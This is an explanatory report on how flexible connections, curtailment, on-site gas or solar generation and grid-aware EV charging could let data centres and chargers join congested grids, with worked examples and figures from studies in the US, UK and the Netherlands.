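Network companies refuse new customers when the grid lacks the capacity to supply them in its busiest hours, so a customer that can cut its demand in those hours may be able to join a full grid. Demand is much lower most of the time. In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study of 22 large grid areas in the United States, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) found that average demand was only 53% of the peak.

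A flexible connection, also called non-firm, gives the customer power sooner than a firm connection would, but in return the customer must reduce demand when the network is busy. How much room this frees depends on how often the customer has to cut demand, how deeply, and for how long at a time.

### A 20 MW load on a network with 5 MW to spare

Suppose a network has a firm capacity of 100 MW and existing customers draw 95 MW at the peak. An ordinary new customer could draw up to 5 MW. A data centre that wants a steady 20 MW could still connect if it cut its demand whenever the other customers used more than 80 MW. If this happens for 200 hours a year, and total demand would otherwise exceed the limit by an average of 5 MW during those hours, the data centre gives up 200 × 5 = 1,000 MWh. Running at 20 MW all year would use 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 MWh, so the data centre loses about 0.6% of its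 energy.

In the worst hour, the data centre has to cut much more than that. When the other customers reach 95 MW, it can draw only 5 MW, so it has to cut 15 MW, or 75% of its demand. A site that could cut no more than 25% would be limited to 6.7 MW, because 75% of 6.7 MW is 5 MW. One that could cut 40% could connect 8.3 MW. On this network, a site can therefore connect more demand if it can make one deep cut than if it is willing to make many shallow ones.

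The number of hours when a new load must cut its power use also rises quickly with its size. A 40 MW data centre would have to cut back whenever the other users drew more than 60 MW. If they average about 50 MW, this could happen for several hours on most days.

The cuts can be much rarer if the operator asks for them only after a fault. The 100 MW limit assumes that the largest component has already failed. If that component is out of service 1% of the time, it would be unavailable for about two of the 200 busy hours each year. After a fault, the data centre would have to cut its demand before the remaining equipment overheated, possibly within minutes.

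### The Duke estimate

Norris and colleagues made a similar calculation for areas that together account for 95% of US peak demand. They took hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 and added the same amount of new load to every hour. Wherever the total exceeded the highest demand recorded in that area for the season, they assumed that the new load would cut the excess. They then looked for the amount of new load at which the cuts averaged a chosen share of the energy it could have used in a year:

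| Energy the new load gives up | New load (GW) | Hours a year with a cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The cuts in the first row are equivalent to switching off completely for 22 hours a year. They are spread over 85 hours, so the average cut is about a quarter of the load, and in 88% of those hours the new load keeps at least half its power. Larger cuts bring diminishing gains, since giving up 20 times as much energy makes room for less than three times as much load.

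Here too, averages understate the cuts needed in the worst hour. In an area's hour of record demand, existing customers were already using all the capacity the method allows, so the new load would have had to shut down entirely.

The study leaves out transmission limits and how fast power plants can change their output. Norris and colleagues therefore warn that the results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the system can take. The calculation also ignores the reserve power plants that planners keep beyond the record peak, which makes the estimate cautious in that respect. The industry nevertheless uses the estimate as a reference point. The AI Energy Management Alliance, which Google, Nvidia and the software company Emerald AI launched in September 2026, says that flexible operation could make room for roughly 100 GW. Norris has since taken an energy policy job at Google, according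 to Latitude Media's *The long-term grid impacts of data center flexibility*.

### Deeper cuts, and in the wrong places

In November 2026, researchers from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the climate company Watershed and MIT tested the idea with a more detailed model in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026). They divided the country into 16 regions and kept power plants and batteries at their 2024 level. The model simulated those plants and the lines between regions hour by hour for a year, and placed the new load wherever it would need the fewest cuts.

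| New load (GW) | Energy it gives up | Hours a year with a cut, on average | Regions where the deepest cut exceeds 90% | Longest cut in any region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Under 0.1% | 2 | 7 of 16 | 3 hours |
| 50 | Under 0.1% | 16 | 14 of 16 | 8 hours |
| 100 | 0.5% | 146 | 15 of 16 | 43 hours |
| 150 | 1.5% | 459 | 15 of 16 | 137 hours |

The two studies agree almost exactly that about 100 GW of new load would give up 0.5% of its energy use. But Johnson and colleagues show that even with 50 GW, a data centre in most regions would have to switch off almost completely, or supply its own power, for at least an hour a year. With 150 GW, one region would need cuts lasting nearly six days. They consider 100 GW about twice what is practical.

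Developers are also not building where the grid has room. EPRI expects 49 GW of new data centre demand between 2024 and 2030. Based on announced projects, the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, would get about 13 GW of this, but it would get less than 4 GW if companies chose sites by available capacity. With the announced projects and no new power plants, data centres there would have to cut their power use during more than 550 hours a year, giving up about 2% of their energy.

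Johnson and colleagues call their results upper bounds, mainly because the model leaves out limits on power lines within each region. But they also assume that no region had more power plants in 2024 than its reserve rules required. This assumption probably lowers their estimates, since any region with a surplus would have more room than the model shows.

Neither study shows whether a particular city's substation has room. The Duke estimate of 18 GW for PJM, at 0.5% curtailment, covers a region that includes Northern Virginia, where transmission lines have been in short supply. Switching off a data centre in Ohio does not relieve an overloaded line in Virginia. *Shift or curtail?* (2026) raises the same objection, that the method does not identify where on the network flexibility is needed.

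*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins, 2025) comes closer to the local question by modelling six hypothetical 500 MW sites with real transmission data from an unnamed utility in PJM (Latitude Media, *A Google-backed blueprint for FERC's data center fast lane*). In the model, grid power was available at each site for more than 99% of hours, and on-site equipment had to run for only 40 to 70 hours a year. A flexible connection could in some cases shorten the wait by as much as five years (Energy Connects, *Flexible Power Accelerates Data-Center Projects, Princeton Says*). Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, and six sites in one utility's area are too few to show how common such sites are.

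The expected savings on power plants are smaller than the savings in time. According to Utility Dive's report on the same study, each gigawatt of ordinary data centre demand adds US$764 million to the cost of supplying the system, and making 20% of the connection conditional saves US$78 million of that, or about a tenth. In a second Duke study, which covered a ten-year period, Ross and Ewing estimated that the country could avoid up to 15% of new gas plant construction, or roughly 12 GW, if data centres disconnected in the costliest 1 or 2% of peak hours. Evolved Energy Research, a consultancy, also concludes that flexibility can get projects running sooner but cannot replace new lines and power plants in the long run.

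### Tests of slower computing

A data centre can take less power from the grid by doing less computing or by using on-site batteries or generators. Parker (2026), in *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*, counts both as flexibility. Both reduce the load on a full substation in the same way, but they differ in cost, pollution and how much they can cut the data centre's demand on the grid.

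Emerald AI has tested the first method with several partners. Its software can limit the power of each chip, pause less urgent jobs, or give a job fewer chips. Training jobs regularly save their progress, so they can stop and resume later.

| Test | Size | Reduction | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 GPUs, about 100 kW for the chips alone | 25% of power | Three hours, on two days |
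| London, December 2025, emergencies | 96 GPUs, 130 kW in total | 30% of power, and 40% in further tests | Reached within 40 seconds and in about a minute |
| London, December 2025, long cuts | The same GPUs | 10–40% of power | Two to ten hours |
| Virginia, during a winter peak | A cluster serving users' requests | 10% of requests moved to Illinois | During the peak event |

In Phoenix, Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, 2025) sorted jobs into four classes, from those that had to run at full speed to those that could lose up to half their speed over three to six hours. Across 33 experiments, no job slowed by more than its class allowed. The local utilities set the targets for the two main tests, but the experimenters chose the mix of jobs and the permitted slowdowns, with advice from industry. Jobs that had to run at full speed occupied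 0 to 44% of the machines. A commercial data centre may have less work that can be slowed.

The London test was harder in some ways because the software did not know when jobs would start or finish, and some requests came without warning. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software met more than 200 power targets over five days while the most important jobs kept nearly their full speed. The work was mainly training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and batch inference, so little of it kept a person waiting for a result.

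National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* suggests that Britain's data centres could provide more than 2 GW of flexibility by 2030, when National Grid expects their demand to exceed 6 GW. The estimate is about a third of that demand and assumes that most sites could do what the London cluster did. That cluster was about 15,000 times smaller than 2 GW. National Grid's investment arm also has a stake in Emerald AI. A larger test may come from Aurora, a flexible Nvidia data centre of nearly 100 MW in Virginia.

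The mix of work at a data centre limits how much software can cut its demand. Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that answering requests uses 60% of an AI model's annual energy and training uses 30%. If 60% of a site's power serves people who are waiting, pausing everything else cuts demand by 40%. Some requests can wait, as batch jobs do, and others can go to another city, as in the Virginia test, if that city has idle chips and spare grid capacity at that moment.

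### Batteries and generators for the rest

On the network with 5 MW to spare, the 20 MW data centre has to cut 15 MW in the worst hour. Slowing its computers to cut power use by 40%, as was done in London, would provide 8 MW. The remaining 7 MW has to come from batteries or generators, unless the owner shuts down most of the site.

Batteries work well when the peak is short. A 28 MWh battery can supply 7 MW for four hours. If a data centre needs an average of 5 MW from it, the battery runs out in under six hours, too soon to cover an eight-hour peak. It then has to recharge before the next peak, which adds to demand later in the day. Con Edison also rejected batteries in Queens because the shortages there were long. The batteries in a data centre's uninterruptible power supply are usually sized to last only minutes.

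Most data centres already own emergency generators, which can run for as long as they have fuel. Running them during every peak is harder, because diesel engines pollute the air and their permits often limit how many hours they may run. In west London, the Greater London Authority helped two stalled building projects get grid power instead of using temporary generators. It estimates that this avoided at least 22 tonnes of nitrogen oxides and 7,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

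Equipment bought only for flexibility is also expensive for how little it is used. Johnson and colleagues point out that a generator that runs for a few hours a year produces very costly electricity. If a data centre buys one so that the utility doesn't have to build a power plant, some of the expense just moves from the utility to the data centre. The purchase may also draw on the same scarce supply of equipment as the power plant would have.

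### What idle chips cost

Slowing the computers needs no extra equipment, but it leaves expensive chips idle. If the chips and building cost US$30 million per megawatt and last five years, a 20 MW site costs US$120 million a year, or about US$685 for each megawatt-hour it could use. That is more than ten times a wholesale electricity price of US$50 per megawatt-hour, so few owners would switch off just to save on power.

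Accepting cuts makes more sense when the alternative is waiting for a connection. Giving up 1,000 MWh a year costs this site about US$0.7 million. One extra year of operation provides as much computing as the site would lose in about 175 years of such cuts. A developer who could connect three years sooner should therefore find the cuts easy to accept, if customers' contracts allow them.

This helps explain why data centres have seldom joined demand response, in which large customers are paid to use less at busy times. Norris and colleagues blame modest payments and contracts that penalise interruptions. Colocation operators also need many tenants to agree. Cryptocurrency miners have been much more willing, because they lose less by stopping. One mining company in Texas at times cut its demand by 95%, and in one month it earned more from demand response than from mining Bitcoin.

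A data centre also loses less work from delays if it has spare computing capacity later to catch up. If every chip is already busy day and night, the delayed work is lost.

### Connections that come with cuts

Several American grid operators now offer or require flexibility, but the rules serve different purposes. The requirements to cut power use in Texas's Senate Bill 6 are meant for emergencies, when ERCOT would otherwise have to black out other customers. They protect households during a power shortage, but a data centre near Dallas may still have to wait for a new local line.

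Texas also has a voluntary option that relates more directly to connections. In 2022, ERCOT set up an interim process for large loads that wanted to connect within two years. It proposed to treat loads as flexible in its studies if they let it control their demand, so that it might connect more megawatts. By 2023, more than 750 MW of computing load, mainly cryptocurrency mining, had registered as controllable.

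Energy Central's *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid* reported in August 2025 that the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) planned faster connections for data centres that agreed to cut their demand or bring their own backup power. The conditional service that federal regulators approved in June 2026 follows this approach. Customers accept non-firm service, so SPP can reduce their supply when the network is short of capacity.

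SPP's general rules for large loads, which regulators accepted in January 2026, let it enforce such cuts. They cover sites of at least 10 MW on lines of up to 69 kV, and at least 50 MW on higher-voltage lines. Climate Solutions Law explains that the operator can disconnect these sites remotely, and that their demand may not change by more than 20 MW a minute. This limit should prevent sudden changes that disturb the wider grid, since a 200 MW site would need ten minutes to shut down.

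PJM's board has approved a framework that lets data centres choose between bringing new generation and accepting early curtailment in return for a faster connection, Latitude Media reports. The US Department of Energy also proposed that regulators speed up connection studies for customers that agree to curtailment, according to the Nicholas Institute, the Duke centre behind the original estimate.

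Agreements that limit only the total energy cut could mislead both sides. A limit of 0.25% of annual energy could allow one complete shutdown of 22 hours, or 175 hours with demand cut by 12.5%. Johnson and colleagues recommend that agreements state the depth, frequency and maximum length of cuts separately. Norris and colleagues add that a customer paying for firm service would need to make cuts only until the network upgrades were finished.

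Accepting occasional cuts in demand can also make room for a larger load on a local feeder. Sarker and Dahlin (2026), in *Risk-Aware Hosting Capacity Analysis for Flexible Load Interconnection in Distribution Networks*, simulated a vehicle-charging station on a standard test feeder with household demand from New York. The network company could cut the station's demand by up to about 20%, for up to 1% of the year. The first few cuts made room for a much larger station, because only a few moments in the year limited its size. Further cuts added little, because the limit on the size of each cut then mattered more.

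### Slower charging in the Netherlands

Electric cars are easier to interrupt than data centres because most stay plugged in for much longer than they need. Dutch network companies call the practice of adapting charging to the load on the network *netbewust laden*, or grid-aware charging, and several trials have measured how much it helps:

| Trial | Scale | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public chargers in nine regions, November 2024 to March 2025 | 800 posts with 1,600 charging points | Less power at busy hours | Charging peak halved |
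| Home chargers, October 2024 to January 2025 | 330 customers | Less power from 5 p.m. to 9 p.m. on weekdays, or a price incentive | Evening peak up to 68% lower for customers on fixed tariffs |

AutoRAI's *Experiment met laadpalen die nauwelijks stroom leveren is groot succes* describes the public trial, in which many drivers could charge later without difficulty. The network company Enexis ran the trial with the charging company Vattenfall and two provinces. In the home trial, described in Liander's *Rapportage Pilot Netbewust thuisladen* (2025), the best result, 68%, applies only to customers who pay the same price at all hours. Customers on hourly prices already had a reason to avoid the evening, so they had less charging left to move.

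In Utrecht, Stedin, the city and the charging industry tested slower charging during the evening peak and found that it greatly reduced the load on the network in those hours, according to Drimble's *Afknijpen van laadpalen voorkomt netcongestie* (2026). Stedin had earlier started a public debate by calling for all public chargers to be switched off between 4 p.m. and 9 p.m., as Englebert reported. Slowing the chargers is easier on drivers than switching them off, because cars can still get some power in the evening.

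Enexis also went beyond trials in the winter of 2025–26, when it slowed public chargers supplied through 14 large transformers in the south of the Netherlands where it saw or expected overloading, according to TenderNed's *Huidige status congestie met betrekking tot netbewust laden*. These chargers followed a fixed daily schedule.

On 12 November 2026, the network companies introduced a more precise version for public chargers in Utrecht, Gelderland and the Flevopolder. The network company announces where and when it needs less charging, and the charging company slows or briefly pauses the participating chargers there until the load falls. According to Netbeheer Nederland's *Openbare laadpunten gaan meebewegen met drukte op lokaal stroomnet*, some drivers will be warned, in some cases a day ahead. This system should waste less charging time than a fixed schedule. It may also reduce the risk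 of a new peak when every charger restarts at 9 p.m., if the network company staggers the restart.

Drivers can usually opt out if they need the car sooner, which makes the scheme easier to accept but harder for a network company to rely on. The share of drivers who opt out should be fairly predictable among thousands of cars, but on a street transformer that serves ten chargers, two or three drivers in a hurry could use up the spare capacity.

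Dutch drivers also seem to be avoiding the busy hours without being told to. In a survey, RVO (2025) found less charging between 4 p.m. and 9 p.m. than in earlier years. But 67% of respondents had private parking at home, compared with 27% of Dutch households, so the finding may not apply to people in city flats.

### Savings from cars and data centres compared

If each car adds 1.4 kW to the peak, as in the earlier examples, halving the charging peak frees 0.7 kW per car, or 7 MW for 10,000 cars. A 100 MW data centre that slows its computers by 25% frees 25 MW, as much as about 36,000 cars would.

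Each megawatt reduction in demand from car charging can be worth more than the same reduction at a large data centre, because it relieves every level of the network from the street upwards, while the data centre's reduction usually relieves the network only from the supply point upwards.

Managing cars together with other household equipment can free more room. Nair and colleagues simulated a feeder with solar panels, batteries, heat pumps and a small number of electric cars. Coordinating them every five minutes raised the share of homes that could have a heat pump from 9% to 55%. This is a best case, and a real scheme would need thousands of households to let someone else adjust their heating, batteries and cars.

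### Power from parked cars

Delaying charging can reduce peak demand by no more than the cars' own share of it. Vehicle-to-grid charging can reduce it further because parked cars supply power to other customers, but both the car and the charger must support two-way power flow. *Charged with potential* (Letcher, Britton and Hoggett, 2026) reviews Utrecht Energized, a project that does this with shared cars.

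Electric cars could free much more capacity if they returned power to the grid as well as pausing their charging. Suppose a substation serves 10,000 electric cars that add 14 MW to the evening peak. Stopping all their charging would cut the peak by at most 14 MW. If 2,000 of them were plugged in and each returned 7 kW, they would supply another 14 MW, enough for several thousand homes.

The cars could not supply this power for long. Over three hours, each would give up 21 kWh, three times what a typical car uses in a day, and would need at least that much back before morning. A car-sharing company also has to keep enough charge for the next booking. But it controls the whole fleet, so it can plan around bookings more easily than a network company can persuade thousands of private owners to take part. The peak reductions measured in the Dutch trials all came from delayed charging, so they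 are not evidence of how much power parked cars would return to the grid.

### Trying to buy flexibility in London and Utrecht

Flexible demand can help a network company only if someone offers it for sale. In May 2024, SSEN tried to buy 81 MW of flexibility in west London for the following winter, and in August it sought another 160 MW for later years. Both times it got less than it wanted. When SSEN asked why, companies that pool many small customers into one offer said the area had too few suitable batteries, generators and flexible customers. By February 2025, SSEN had signed framework agreements with all the major providers, so a lack of interested companies was probably not the main problem.

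At 0.7 kW per car, supplying 81 MW would take about 116,000 electric cars. The 22 data centres that Arup counted in the area had a combined IT load of 273 MW, so a 30% cut at these sites alone could in theory have provided about 82 MW. But many of them have promised tenants uninterrupted power. They also have much less reason to be flexible than new data centres, because they were already connected and SSEN could not offer them a faster connection in exchange.

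Utrecht has tried to combine many kinds of flexibility. Energy Board Utrecht's *Zo maken we plek op het stroomnet* (2025) lists ten measures, including storage, controllable power plants, grid-aware charging and congestion management, in which the network company arranges for businesses to use less at busy times. As Arup found, a megawatt from one of these measures does not always free a megawatt for a new customer. The tenth measure was a waiting list for small users, and in July 2026 Stedin paused new connections in part of the province.

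## Can data centres avoid the wait by moving or generating their own power?

A developer who cannot wait for a city grid connection, even a flexible one, can build where the grid has spare capacity or generate power on site. Many do both, because land and fuel are easiest to find far from crowded city grids.

### New destinations soon have queues

The largest AI campuses can go almost anywhere because training does not need to be near users. *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's mid-2026 survey for the data company Cleanview, counted 59 US data centres that planned to generate their own power, about 90 GW in total. Five states, led by Texas, accounted for 83% of this capacity. Developers favoured places with large gas fields and quick approvals. In Wyoming, some build in existing industrial parks to avoid an 18-month state review.

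Amazon has bought a site in Pecos County, West Texas, with a permit for a 7.65 GW gas plant, according to Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*. That is more than six times the expected peak demand of the Abilene campus. The site will have no grid connection at first.

Moving helps most if a developer arrives early. Requests from large customers in Texas rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025 and 474 GW by August 2026. The state's audit then held up real projects as well as speculative ones. Walton (2026) reports in *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* that BloombergNEF estimated the pause put 20% of planned US data centre capacity at risk of delay.

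The same thing happened earlier around Columbus, Ohio. The utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in March 2023 to study 30 GW of expected demand, and did not resume until July 2025. A developer who left Northern Virginia for Columbus that spring could have waited more than two years just to sign a contract.

### Temporary and permanent power plants

Data centres often generate power on site until their grid connection is ready. Elon Musk's xAI brought mobile gas generators to its Colossus site in Memphis in June 2024 and had the first computers running by early September. Meta plans to run a data centre in El Paso on 813 small gas generators, totalling 366 MW, for five years before the plant may connect to the local grid.

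The large campus at Abilene outgrew its first bridging power plant within a year. The developer, Crusoe, ordered ten turbines in December 2024 and completed a 360 MW plant there 13 months later, which could have powered everything running on the site at the time. By November 2026 the campus needed nearly 1.1 GW, including cooling. The first plant could cover only about a third of that, and the rest had to come from the grid or from more turbines. Crusoe plans to have about 1 GW of generation on the site eventually, which can serve as backup once the grid connection proves reliable.

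Other developers plan to do without the grid altogether. The Monarch campus in West Virginia has ordered 2 GW of gas engines, and the Joule campus in Utah has ordered 4 GW. Nobody has run engines of this kind at such a scale, so both projects could easily be late.

### What on-site power costs

Plants differ greatly in how soon they can arrive. The costs below are rough calculations for a 100 MW data centre that draws 80 MW on average:

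| Type of plant | Time to obtain | Greenhouse gases per MWh | Rough cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gas turbines | Two weeks to install a mobile unit that is in stock; about a year at Abilene | 705 kg | US$58 |
| Gas engines | 8 to 19 months for Monarch's order | 740 kg | Probably similar to small turbines |
| Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity without burning it | Depends on one main manufacturer's output | 7–10% above the US grid average | Up to US$119 in one contract, probably before gas |
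| Large combined-cycle gas plant | Early 2030s for some turbine orders | 7–10% above the US grid average | US$55 |
| Solar panels with batteries | Usually one to two years once the land is ready | Almost none in operation | US$86 |
| New nuclear reactor | About 2030 at the earliest | Almost none in operation | US$143 before fuel |

The gas figures are based on construction costs from an analysis by Martos (2026) of the research group Global Energy Monitor. Simple turbines cost US$1,375 per kilowatt, and combined-cycle plants, which use the turbine's waste heat to make more electricity, cost US$2,000. The other assumptions are that the owner pays 10% of the construction cost each year and buys gas at US$4 per million British thermal units (Btu). A small simple turbine needs about 9.5 million Btu to produce a megawatt-hour, compared with 6.5 million for a combined-cycle plant, and the extra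 fuel cancels out its lower construction cost. Maintenance, spare units and pipelines would add to both figures.

Generating power on site only until the grid connection is ready can cost much more. If the owner has to recover the whole price of a small turbine in three years, the electricity costs about US$103 per megawatt-hour. Selling the turbine afterwards, or keeping it in place of diesel generators, would recover part of its price.

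The fuel-cell figure comes from a ten-year agreement between the cloud company Nebius and the manufacturer Bloom Energy, worth up to US$2.6 billion. It assumes the full fee covers only the first phase, which guarantees about 250 MW. If the fee also covers later phases, the cost is lower.

The solar calculation assumes 320 MW of panels at US$1 million per megawatt and 1,120 MWh of batteries at US$250,000 per megawatt-hour. The panels would cover about six square kilometres. This system would power the site through an ordinary night but not a cloudy week, so a developer would probably combine solar with gas. The nuclear figure assumes US$10,000 per kilowatt. Meta has nuclear contracts, but under the largest it buys power from existing plants, and its partner Williams is building gas-fired generation for it in Ohio.

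Data centre owners can afford these prices. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius US$17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW of computing in New Jersey, which is about US$1,300 for each megawatt-hour the site could use. Adding US$50 per megawatt-hour to the price of electricity would take less than 4% of that revenue. An owner who waited a year for cheaper grid power would lose all of that year's income.

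### Reliability and emissions

A site without a grid connection has to provide its own backup. A 400 MW data centre that relied on one large turbine would lose all its power if the turbine failed, while one with twenty 20 MW units would lose only 5% if one unit failed. Developers therefore have a reason to choose small units even when large ones are available. Training jobs can stop and resume, so power failures disrupt them less than work for waiting users.

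Gas plants alone cannot keep up with the swings in a training job's power demand. Some of the fastest engines take about seven seconds to go from zero to full power, while the load can change in less than a second, so many sites add batteries. Meta's planned 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, includes batteries that can supply 339 MW for two hours.

Engines and small turbines are the quickest plants to install, but also among the dirtiest. Hausfather (2026), in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*, found that they emitted 63–80% more than average grid power in Texas, PJM and the United States as a whole, counting methane leaks. These averages somewhat understate the emissions from connecting a new data centre to the grid, since it would often make existing gas plants run harder. Even so, in Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal makes the local grid unusually dirty, Hausfather found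 that engines and small turbines would emit 55–64% more than a new combined-cycle plant.

### How much is actually running?

Most on-site power is still only planned. Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives Cleanview's later figures, which suggest rapid growth from a small base:

| Count | Operating | Under construction | Total planned |
|---|---|---|---|
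| Thomas, mid-2026 | 2.0 GW | 1.1 GW | About 90 GW |
| Martos, August 2026 | – | 16.9 GW | 189 GW |
| Newsroom America, November 2026 | 4.9 GW | 15.8 GW | More than 115 GW |

Martos includes plants built mainly to serve data centres even if they are on a different site, which helps explain the larger total. The construction figures are harder to reconcile. Thomas (2026) said in October, in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, that capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled since June, which would make it about 4.4 GW. The November figure may include plants whose data centres are under construction but whose generators have not arrived.

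The operating figure is more useful, and it has grown faster than Cleanview expected. In mid-2026 Thomas forecast about 3 GW by the end of the year and 5 to 13 GW by the end of 2027. The 4.9 GW reported in November is almost at the low end of the 2027 forecast, a year early. Part of the increase may come from better counting, since the tracker now covers more than 100 plants. Still, only about 4% of the planned capacity is running.

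*US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that on-site plants will power well over half of new US data centres from 2028. For that to happen, developers would need to obtain far more equipment, gas and permits than they have so far.

### Turbines, pipelines and air permits

Three manufacturers control roughly 80% of the market for the largest gas turbines, and some customers have to wait until the early 2030s for delivery. Developers have turned to other types of generator and new suppliers. According to Martos, planned engine capacity for data centres more than tripled in six months, to 45 GW. Crusoe ordered 29 turbines for US$1.25 billion from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft developer that had never sold a power plant. Boom expects to deliver the first in 2027.

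Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues argue that the turbine shortage was far easier to overcome than many feared. The rise in operating capacity supports this claim, but it does not show that suppliers can equip every planned site. More than half of the gas projects tied to data centres have not named a manufacturer. Bloom was making about 1 GW of fuel cells a year in mid-2026, and Project Jupiter, a single campus in New Mexico, would need 2.45 GW.

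Jupiter's developers chose fuel cells partly because neighbours objected to turbines. Fuel cells emit about 92% less nitrogen oxide than turbines, but they also run on gas, and the state blocked the pipeline that would have supplied them. Many other sites could face the same problem, because more than 80% of announced on-site generation would depend on gas, according to S&P Global.

Air permits cause delays too. In Memphis, xAI ran some of its turbines without permits and was still in legal disputes over them in November 2026. In New Jersey, Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant. Seven of the nine stages of Nebius's contract with Microsoft depend on that plant.

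Texas has linked air permits to the grid queue. On 21 September 2026 the governor told the state's environmental regulator to suspend all data centre permits until ERCOT finished its audit, according to Enerdata's *Texas (US) freezes data centre permits amid grid and resource concerns* (2026). A new site that planned to use no grid power could therefore still have to wait for the audit. But developers have kept ordering equipment. In December the Houston company ERock announced an agreement to supply generators for a 486 MW campus in Texas, as Proctor (2026) reports in *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus*.

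### Data centres beside existing power stations

A data centre beside an existing power station needs no new turbine and may need little new transmission. But the station was already supplying other customers, so the region may have to replace the power the data centre takes. The data centre may also rely on the grid when the station breaks down.

PJM, the largest US grid operator, had no clear rules for such sites. On 18 December 2025 federal regulators ruled that its terms were unreasonable for this reason (FERC, 2025). They told PJM to add three new services to its ordinary one, which Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* describes:

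| Service | What the data centre can draw from the grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network service | Its entire demand, and it pays on that basis |
| Interim non-firm service | Power that PJM can cut, until the upgrades for ordinary service are ready |
| Firm contract demand | A fixed amount of firm power, with its own generation covering the rest |
| Non-firm contract demand | A chosen amount that PJM can cut |

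For example, a 500 MW data centre beside a 400 MW power station could reserve 100 MW of firm power from the grid. If the station failed, the data centre would have to cut its demand by 400 MW or use batteries. The grid would need capacity for only 100 MW, provided the site's controls worked.

The December order also limits a way of avoiding transmission charges. Customers in PJM could previously subtract any amount of on-site generation from the demand used to calculate those charges. The order led to a limit of 50 MW at each location, although arrangements already under contract can keep the old terms.

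On 18 June 2026 FERC upheld most of the order, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) explains. FERC opened the new services to data centres with private power plants on their own side of the meter. It also told PJM to price non-firm service below firm service and to let customers reserve as little as 0 MW of it. PJM had wanted to end a customer's service after one failure to obey a limit, but FERC gave customers a second chance. Customers who choose firm contract demand cannot switch to the non-firm version for five years.

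PJM proposed to start these services in June 2029, three and a half years after the original order, because it has to change its market software and buy generating capacity for firm customers. FERC urged PJM to consider an earlier date. Some prices and study procedures were still unsettled.

PJM also proposed a separate plan to cut supply to large customers that do not bring matching new generation, but FERC rejected most of it in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed to study power plants and large customers together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could help developers who plan both at once, because they would no longer have to go through two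 queues.

### Why on-site power rarely suits a dense city

A 100 MW data centre using the same small generators as Meta's El Paso site would need about 222 of them, plus spares. It would burn as much gas in a year as roughly 110,000 homes using 60 million Btu each. City gas pipes may have little spare capacity for that on cold days, when homes need the most heating. In a dense city, the exhaust would also affect many more people than it does in West Texas.

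Some suburban sites can generate their own power. Vantage runs a 132 MW plant at its data centre in Sterling, Virginia, near Washington. New data centres in Dublin must provide generation, but the local network cannot accept it. A plant with no connection to the public grid would avoid the short-circuit problem, but it would need its own backup and would break the Irish rule that it sell into the wholesale market.

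Moving is also harder for the data centres that cities most need nearby, such as those that hold paired databases. These data centres could move only if the customers and cloud services that depend on them moved too.

### Batteries for chargers that cannot move

A vehicle charger is useful only where people park or drive. Driving to a charger 20 km away and back would use about 7 kWh, as much as a typical car uses in a day. A charging company can choose a different street or a site beside a main road, but it cannot move far from its customers, as data centres can by building in West Texas.

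A charging hub's nearest equivalent to on-site generation is a battery that charges slowly from the grid and then helps to charge cars quickly. Suppose a hub on a full part of west London's network can get only 278 kVA, or about 264 kW, which is enough for one 150 kW charger. With a battery, it could serve 200 cars a day, each taking 30 kWh, as long as they do not all arrive at once.

Those cars would need 6,000 kWh over 16 hours, an average of 375 kW. The grid would supply 264 kW and the battery the other 111 kW, or about 1.8 MWh over the day. The hub could recharge the battery in the eight quiet hours overnight, even after losing a tenth of the energy. At US$250,000 per megawatt-hour, the battery would cost about US$450,000, or US$22,500 for each of 20 chargers.

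This works only if the network has spare capacity overnight, and the battery can cover only a short rush. If all 20 chargers ran at full power, a full battery that could supply enough power would run out in about 40 minutes, and the drivers would then have to share 264 kW.

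## How far does the grid slow the growth of AI computing?

The owner of an AI data centre can look for power almost anywhere, so a shortage in one city may have little effect on the world's total AI computing. To judge whether grids slow its growth, it helps to start with the data centres companies already have running, because their plans can be many times larger.

### From announcements to running computers

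Figures for data centre growth usually refer to one of four quantities:

| Quantity | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Announced capacity | Sites that companies have said they will build | Many have no power, customer or money yet |
| Connection requests | Applications to network companies | One project can appear several times |
| Capacity under construction | Sites where building has started | Some will open late |
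| Capacity in use | Sites that are running | Computers rarely draw the full amount |

The market tracker TMIA counts 190 GW at 777 large sites announced since 2024. About 16 GW of this was due to start running in 2026, but only about 5 GW of that was under construction when TMIA counted. The other 11 GW was likely to be late, since a large data centre takes 12 to 18 months to build. Connection requests are larger still, with 474 GW in Texas alone. By comparison, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts AI data centres in use worldwide at about 30 GW at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

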